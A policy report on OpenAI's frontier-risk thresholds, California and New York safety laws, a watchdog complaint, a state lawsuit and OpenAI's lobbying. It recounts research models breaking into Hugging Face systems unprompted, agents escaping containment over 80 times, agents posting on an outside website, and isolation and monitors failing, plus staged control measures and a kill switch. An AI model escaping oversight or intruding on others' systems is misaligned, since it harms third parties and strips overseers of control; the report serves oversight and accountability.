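Also on 28 September, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. It called a full safety case an "aspirational north star" for this documentation and acknowledged that AI safety cases would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

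OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how the company now handles a model in three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a review of its behavior and safeguards before it moves to the next stage. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release. The Safety Advisory Group can examine these decisions.

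OpenAI relies on different protections at each stage:

- During research, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It has its strongest models continually attack the barriers to look for gaps.
- Once staff start using a model for real work, the model may have access to the internet, internal messages and OpenAI's source code. Alignment tests therefore matter more, and the monitors look especially for attempts to move confidential data out of the company.
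- After a public release, OpenAI also relies on its existing account investigations and trusted access programs.

OpenAI also built a central system, Control Room, that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. According to 日本時事新聞, it works even if researchers haven't built a stop function into their own programs, and frontier research models also stop if Control Room fails. This should prevent much of September's delay, but people could still spend hours deciding what an alert means before anyone gives the order. If the system detects an internet connection, it stops the work automatically, without waiting for a person to decide.

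The day before publishing this account, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, both rated Critical in cybersecurity, EconoTimes reported. Eight weeks earlier, OpenAI had treated GPT-6 Sol, the cheaper alternative to Astra, as only High. In under three months, the Critical level had extended beyond OpenAI's flagship, much as the High level had extended to smaller models earlier in the year. GPT-6.2 Astra also reached High in AI self-improvement, which GPT-6 Astra had not.

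### Did the threshold work?

There is a reasonable case that the framework worked. OpenAI found a dangerous capability before release, told the public almost at once, delayed parts of the work and added protections it might otherwise have postponed. Constantin suggested in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (2026) that this may have been the first time a leading AI company had slowed down because of what its own model could do. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he was "proud that we are erring on the side of caution". In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, called the slowdown a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models.

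It's hard to say how much the threshold itself delayed Astra's release. Astra came out 27 days after the August warning, but OpenAI hasn't said when it would otherwise have released the model. The two-week training pause was a response to the Hugging Face incident, and the September pause followed another containment failure. The rating's effect is clearer in the extra restrictions on Astra and the limits on its release.

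Critics can also argue that the rating came too late. Constantin counted at least three escapes by OpenAI's evaluation agents in the three weeks before the August announcement. In July, Fortune reported that AI safety experts thought the models involved in the Hugging Face incident might already have passed OpenAI's red line. The incident resembled the second condition for Critical, since the models broke into another company's systems without anyone telling them to. Whether it met that condition depends on how well defended those systems were and how new the strategy was. The main model involved was a research model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated below Critical. OpenAI didn't plan to release the research model, and later called Astra the first model it had designated Critical.

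OpenAI replies that Astra had no part in the incident and that, judging by later tests, the production safeguards of the time would have prevented it. This is a good answer to the worry that a customer could have caused the same intrusion with a public model. It doesn't answer the criticism about development, because testers have to switch off some safeguards to measure what a model can do. They then rely on isolation and monitoring to prevent harm, and these failed in July.

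The July incident caused nothing on the scale of the severe harm that the framework covers, so the claim that the rating came after the harm it was meant to prevent is partly wrong. The incident was a warning that such harm could start inside the company, and OpenAI called it a "warning shot". It also raises questions about the High level, which already requires protection against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use. A correct Critical rating in June would have helped only if it had led OpenAI to fix its test environments, and OpenAI began most of that work after the break-in.

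## Who can hold OpenAI to its thresholds, and what rules has it asked for?

OpenAI adopted the Preparedness Framework voluntarily, but since January 2026 California has required large AI developers to follow their own published safety policies. OpenAI still writes the thresholds, and only the state's attorney general can sue over a breach, with a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. Members of Congress have sent the company dozens of questions, but by early December Congress did not appear to have passed any of the main bills that would give the federal government a say.

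### What the state laws make binding

California's law, SB 53, places its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company defines its capability thresholds, when it applies safeguards and how it manages risks from internal use. With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments, and can do so in a system card.

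The law doesn't set the thresholds. OpenAI could raise its High threshold without anyone's approval and still comply, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The penalty section, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (reproduced by Public.Law), lists a company's failure to follow its own framework as a separate violation. Legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. That is a thousandth of what OpenAI has offered in subsidized access to its cyber models, so the publicity and legal costs of a case would probably deter it more than the fine.

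How much the law binds OpenAI also depends on how precise its promises are. Anyone can check whether OpenAI published a promised rating. It would be much harder to prove in court that safeguards failed to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, because the framework leaves that judgment to OpenAI's leadership.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies much of California's law:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
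|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds | The developer | The developer |
| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" each subject | "In detail" how it "handles" each subject |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million at first, then $3 million |
| Power to write further rules | No broad power | The state's financial regulator |

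The wording on frameworks comes from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that the original fines were $10 million and $30 million.

The power to write further rules may be the most important difference. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that the regulator has led on cybersecurity enforcement for almost a decade and may want a similar role in AI. The regulator could, for example, specify how much detail a framework needs. But both state laws are at risk, because President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

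Both states define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The threshold in OpenAI's framework is much higher, at thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars. But the states' duty to report incidents is narrower than their definition of risk. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it gets around the developer's controls, happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and materially increases catastrophic risk. It's therefore unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face.

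### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The first public test of SB 53 came within days of GPT-5.3-Codex's release in February 2026. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards that the framework requires for High cyber models.

OpenAI denied breaking the law and called the framework's wording "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It said the extra safeguards apply only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in proxy tests, and that its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

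The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked this autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, read the relevant documents and wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* lists the case under "evading the rules" and cites the system card's introduction, where OpenAI wrote that the High label was "activating the associated safeguards".

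OpenAI's reading fits the rule's likely purpose, because a model that can't work alone for long is less able to escape monitoring. But OpenAI published this condition in the document that announced the release, and a rule doesn't constrain a company much if the company can add conditions on the day the rule first applies.

OpenAI also handled its uncertainty about autonomy differently from its uncertainty about dangerous capabilities. It labeled the model High in cybersecurity as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. It also had no robust test of long-range autonomy, but it did not apply the misalignment safeguards as a precaution.

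SB 53 might not excuse an honest misreading of the framework. The law exempts good-faith statements from its ban on misleading claims, but the exemption doesn't cover the duty to comply with the framework. A court would still have to decide what the framework required.

No one seems to have taken the complaint to court. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and no official finding appears to have been made public by early December.

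### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project made a new complaint in September that is easier to check. In May, OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework, which it uses to comply with SB 53. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the framework commits OpenAI to assessing each new model and assigning it a tier from one to three for each of four kinds of risk: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no such tiers.

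OpenAI answered that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It said the newer document explains how those practices meet legal requirements.

This answer is reasonable for cyber and biological risks, because the system cards cover both at length. It works less well for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't track as a category. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of its assessments under the framework. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune that companies can choose their own rules and only have to follow them.

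### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, eventually acted against OpenAI, but over the Hugging Face incident. He announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI in mid-November.

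In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), California Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. No court has ruled on these allegations.

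The complaint's caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (AP, 2026) also reports the nuisance claim. SB 53 could still come into the case because California's unfair competition law covers business practices that break other laws. Bonta is also asking for an injunction, which could affect OpenAI more than a fine under SB 53 because a court could order the company to change how it tests models.

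### Was the Preparedness team disbanded?

The law also requires a company's framework to describe the internal practices that make sure the company follows the framework. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI denied the report.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) added OpenAI's denial to her story and acknowledged that she should have asked the company for comment before publishing. She also noted that nobody disputes that the work has been divided among existing teams. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

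Constantin's main concern was that no single team now sees all the risks. The research leaders still report to the same person, OpenAI's head of safety, but outsiders can't see how closely they work together. The reorganization doesn't seem to violate the framework, although it could weaken the analysis behind the formal decisions.

### What Congress asked, and what it learned

Between July and September, members of Congress sent OpenAI at least three letters about the Hugging Face incident:

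- On 31 July, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee requested a briefing. In the letter, published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), they were concerned that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect the attack in real time. They also noted that safety guardrails can stop defenders from using AI models to investigate an attack.
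- On 10 August, 29 House Democrats sent 23 numbered questions, published by the Office of Representative Casar (2026), and asked OpenAI to release its logs.
- On 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal sent seven questions about the incident, the outside investigation of it and Astra.

The August letter dealt most directly with the thresholds. The House members asked what level OpenAI had assigned to the models involved, when, and who had decided. They also asked which safeguards that level required and whether OpenAI had put them in place before the test. Returning to GPT-5.3-Codex, they asked what the company was doing to comply with its own framework now that its models had clearly shown long-range autonomy.

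The board's Safety and Security Committee is supposed to oversee OpenAI's leadership on these matters. In his letter, Blumenthal asked when the committee had learned of the breaches and whether OpenAI had rejected any of its recommendations (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). He also asked why OpenAI had released Astra knowing that it was harder to monitor.

OpenAI's replies to these letters don't appear to be public. It has since answered some of the members' questions in public posts, such as what kind of model was mainly responsible.

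OpenAI was less open with its raw records. The House members wrote in August that it had yet to release the relevant logs. Blumenthal, citing The New York Times, wrote that the outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, had received data on only one week of the models' activity. Other researchers later found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written over several weeks by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's.

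California's subpoenas appear to have answered at least one question from House members, who had asked how often models had acted outside their authorized boundaries in the past year. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But he alleges that it refused to give details of all the incidents and otherwise supplied mostly public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. The House members had even less leverage, because OpenAI had no legal duty to answer a letter from individual members of Congress.

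### What OpenAI asked lawmakers for

OpenAI was meanwhile asking for new rules, and its requests grew stronger over the summer. None of them used the labels High or Critical, but most resemble some part of the Preparedness Framework:

| Date (2026) | Request | Closest part of the framework |
|---|---|---|
| June | Federal evaluation of the most capable models before release, with no power to block them | High: tests and safeguards before release |
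| June | Mandatory screening of synthetic DNA and RNA orders | High in biology: the risk that novices make known threats |
| August | Monitoring and stronger security during development, under California law | High security controls; Critical safeguards during development |
| September | Mandatory national rules based on what models can do | The overall approach of tying duties to capabilities |

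Altman visited Washington in early June. He planned to ask Congress for more money for AI testing at the Commerce Department and to argue against requiring government approval of new models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). CAISI, the department's testing body, had already tested GPT-5.5.

The same week, OpenAI published its detailed plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). It proposed that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release, once the agency has enough staff and expertise. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to deploy, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

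This would give outsiders much more information than the Preparedness Framework guarantees, but the same people would still decide whether to release a model. Like the Safety Advisory Group, CAISI could advise against a release but not stop it.

The biosecurity request concerned other companies' products. In a June open letter, Altman and the heads of Anthropic and Microsoft AI asked Congress to require sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen orders and keep records of them. Some of these sellers also signed the letter, and many already screen voluntarily (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*). Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar had introduced a bill in February that would require screening of both orders and customers.

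Screening complements OpenAI's biology safeguards well because it doesn't depend on which model an attacker uses. It could stop a person who got instructions from an open model with no safeguards, the case Altman was most worried about in April. But it would have to be reliable, since SecureBio's tests suggest that models are getting better at evading such checks.

In August, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. It wanted the law to require monitoring for serious incidents while developers are still training and testing their models, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. This went beyond the June plan, which had asked for reports only of incidents "involving deployed models". The models that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, so a rule limited to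 deployed models might have missed the incident.

In September, OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. He wanted companies to notify any organization whose systems their models break into during development. He also endorsed four California bills, including AB 1864, which would require DNA suppliers and makers of benchtop synthesis machines to follow federal screening standards. The others concerned independent safety assessors, AI auditors and children's use of chatbots. Lehane wrote that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the bills and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities.

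### Did OpenAI change its mind about government approval?

In its public statements up to September, OpenAI had not asked for a regulator that could block a release. Lehane still presented the June plan as the path to federal rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, listed "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment" among Lehane's requests, but Lehane's post describes such a gate as something OpenAI had introduced for its own internal use of Astra. He wrote that developers should have to demonstrate effective safeguards against misalignment, but not that they would need a government's permission to proceed.

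Lehane's language about slowing down was stronger than in June. He wanted governments to set "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop". Such a rule could restrict a company more than release approval would, since it could apply before a model is finished, as the Critical threshold does. But he didn't say who would decide whether a company had met the bar. Forlini reported that a few days later Altman called for federal regulation and government help coordinating an international slowdown treaty with China.

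OpenAI's position on state laws changed more clearly. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) warned California's governor against a "patchwork of state rules", and it lobbied against SB 53. In July 2026, Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) praised SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, but said states should not carry out highly technical reviews. Two months later, Lehane backed a California bill to designate organizations qualified to assess AI risks. He still preferred federal rules for such assessments, but wanted states to act until Congress did.

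### National standards or a moat?

Critics argue that OpenAI is asking for rules it can easily accept. Stanciuc wrote that a company asking for regulation "is usually asking to be regulated in a particular way". Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Fortune that stricter development rules could create a "moat" by raising costs for smaller competitors. OpenAI made nearly the same argument in 2025, when it was asking for fewer rules. It wrote that large firms could absorb compliance costs but young companies often could not.

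Lehane answers that the rules should cover only the few well-funded companies building the most capable models. California and New York already impose their main duties only on developers with over $500 million in revenue, so the argument that regulation protects OpenAI from competitors is fairly weak for start-ups. It is stronger for a company trying to catch up with OpenAI, because that company would face the full costs of compliance just as it reached the frontier. Kimura himself accepted that the protections might both help OpenAI and be necessary.

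OpenAI's main argument for national standards is that testing whether a model could help make a biological weapon may require classified information, secure computers and specialists that no state government has. Lehane also argued that conflicting state laws would divert developers' resources from safety and slow the delivery of new models to trusted defenders.

The expertise argument seems right, but it supports federal testing more than it supports the other half of OpenAI's June plan, which was for Congress to override state laws on the same risks. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique from the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) warned that Congress could override those laws quickly, while the federal tests and standards would take years to build. If Congress overrode SB 53, OpenAI could lose its clearest legal duty to follow its own framework before anything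 replaced it.

Khan also found that OpenAI's plan never defines "severe risk", although its rules on testing, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term, and that the deadline means an understaffed CAISI would hardly constrain anyone. Khan contrasted the plan with a proposal that Anthropic published eight days later, under which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Anthropic's proposal makes it harder to argue that no leading developer could accept a government veto.

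### The federal bills in December 2026

Members of Congress had made several proposals on frontier AI by September, but none of the main ones appears to have become law by early December.

Three of them bear directly on OpenAI's requests:

- Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, around the time of OpenAI's June plan. In July, Lehane called it "a productive step forward" and wrote that many of its provisions deserved support.
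- Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make independent audits mandatory, according to his September letter. OpenAI's June plan also included a yearly independent audit.
- The Cotton–Klobuchar bill would require the DNA screening that Altman and the other executives asked for.

The audit in OpenAI's plan would check whether the company follows its own framework, but not whether the thresholds are set at the right level. Federal testing could provide better evidence on that, though Khan expects the methods and institutions to take years to build. In December 2026, OpenAI's thresholds still depended mainly on the company and on state enforcement.
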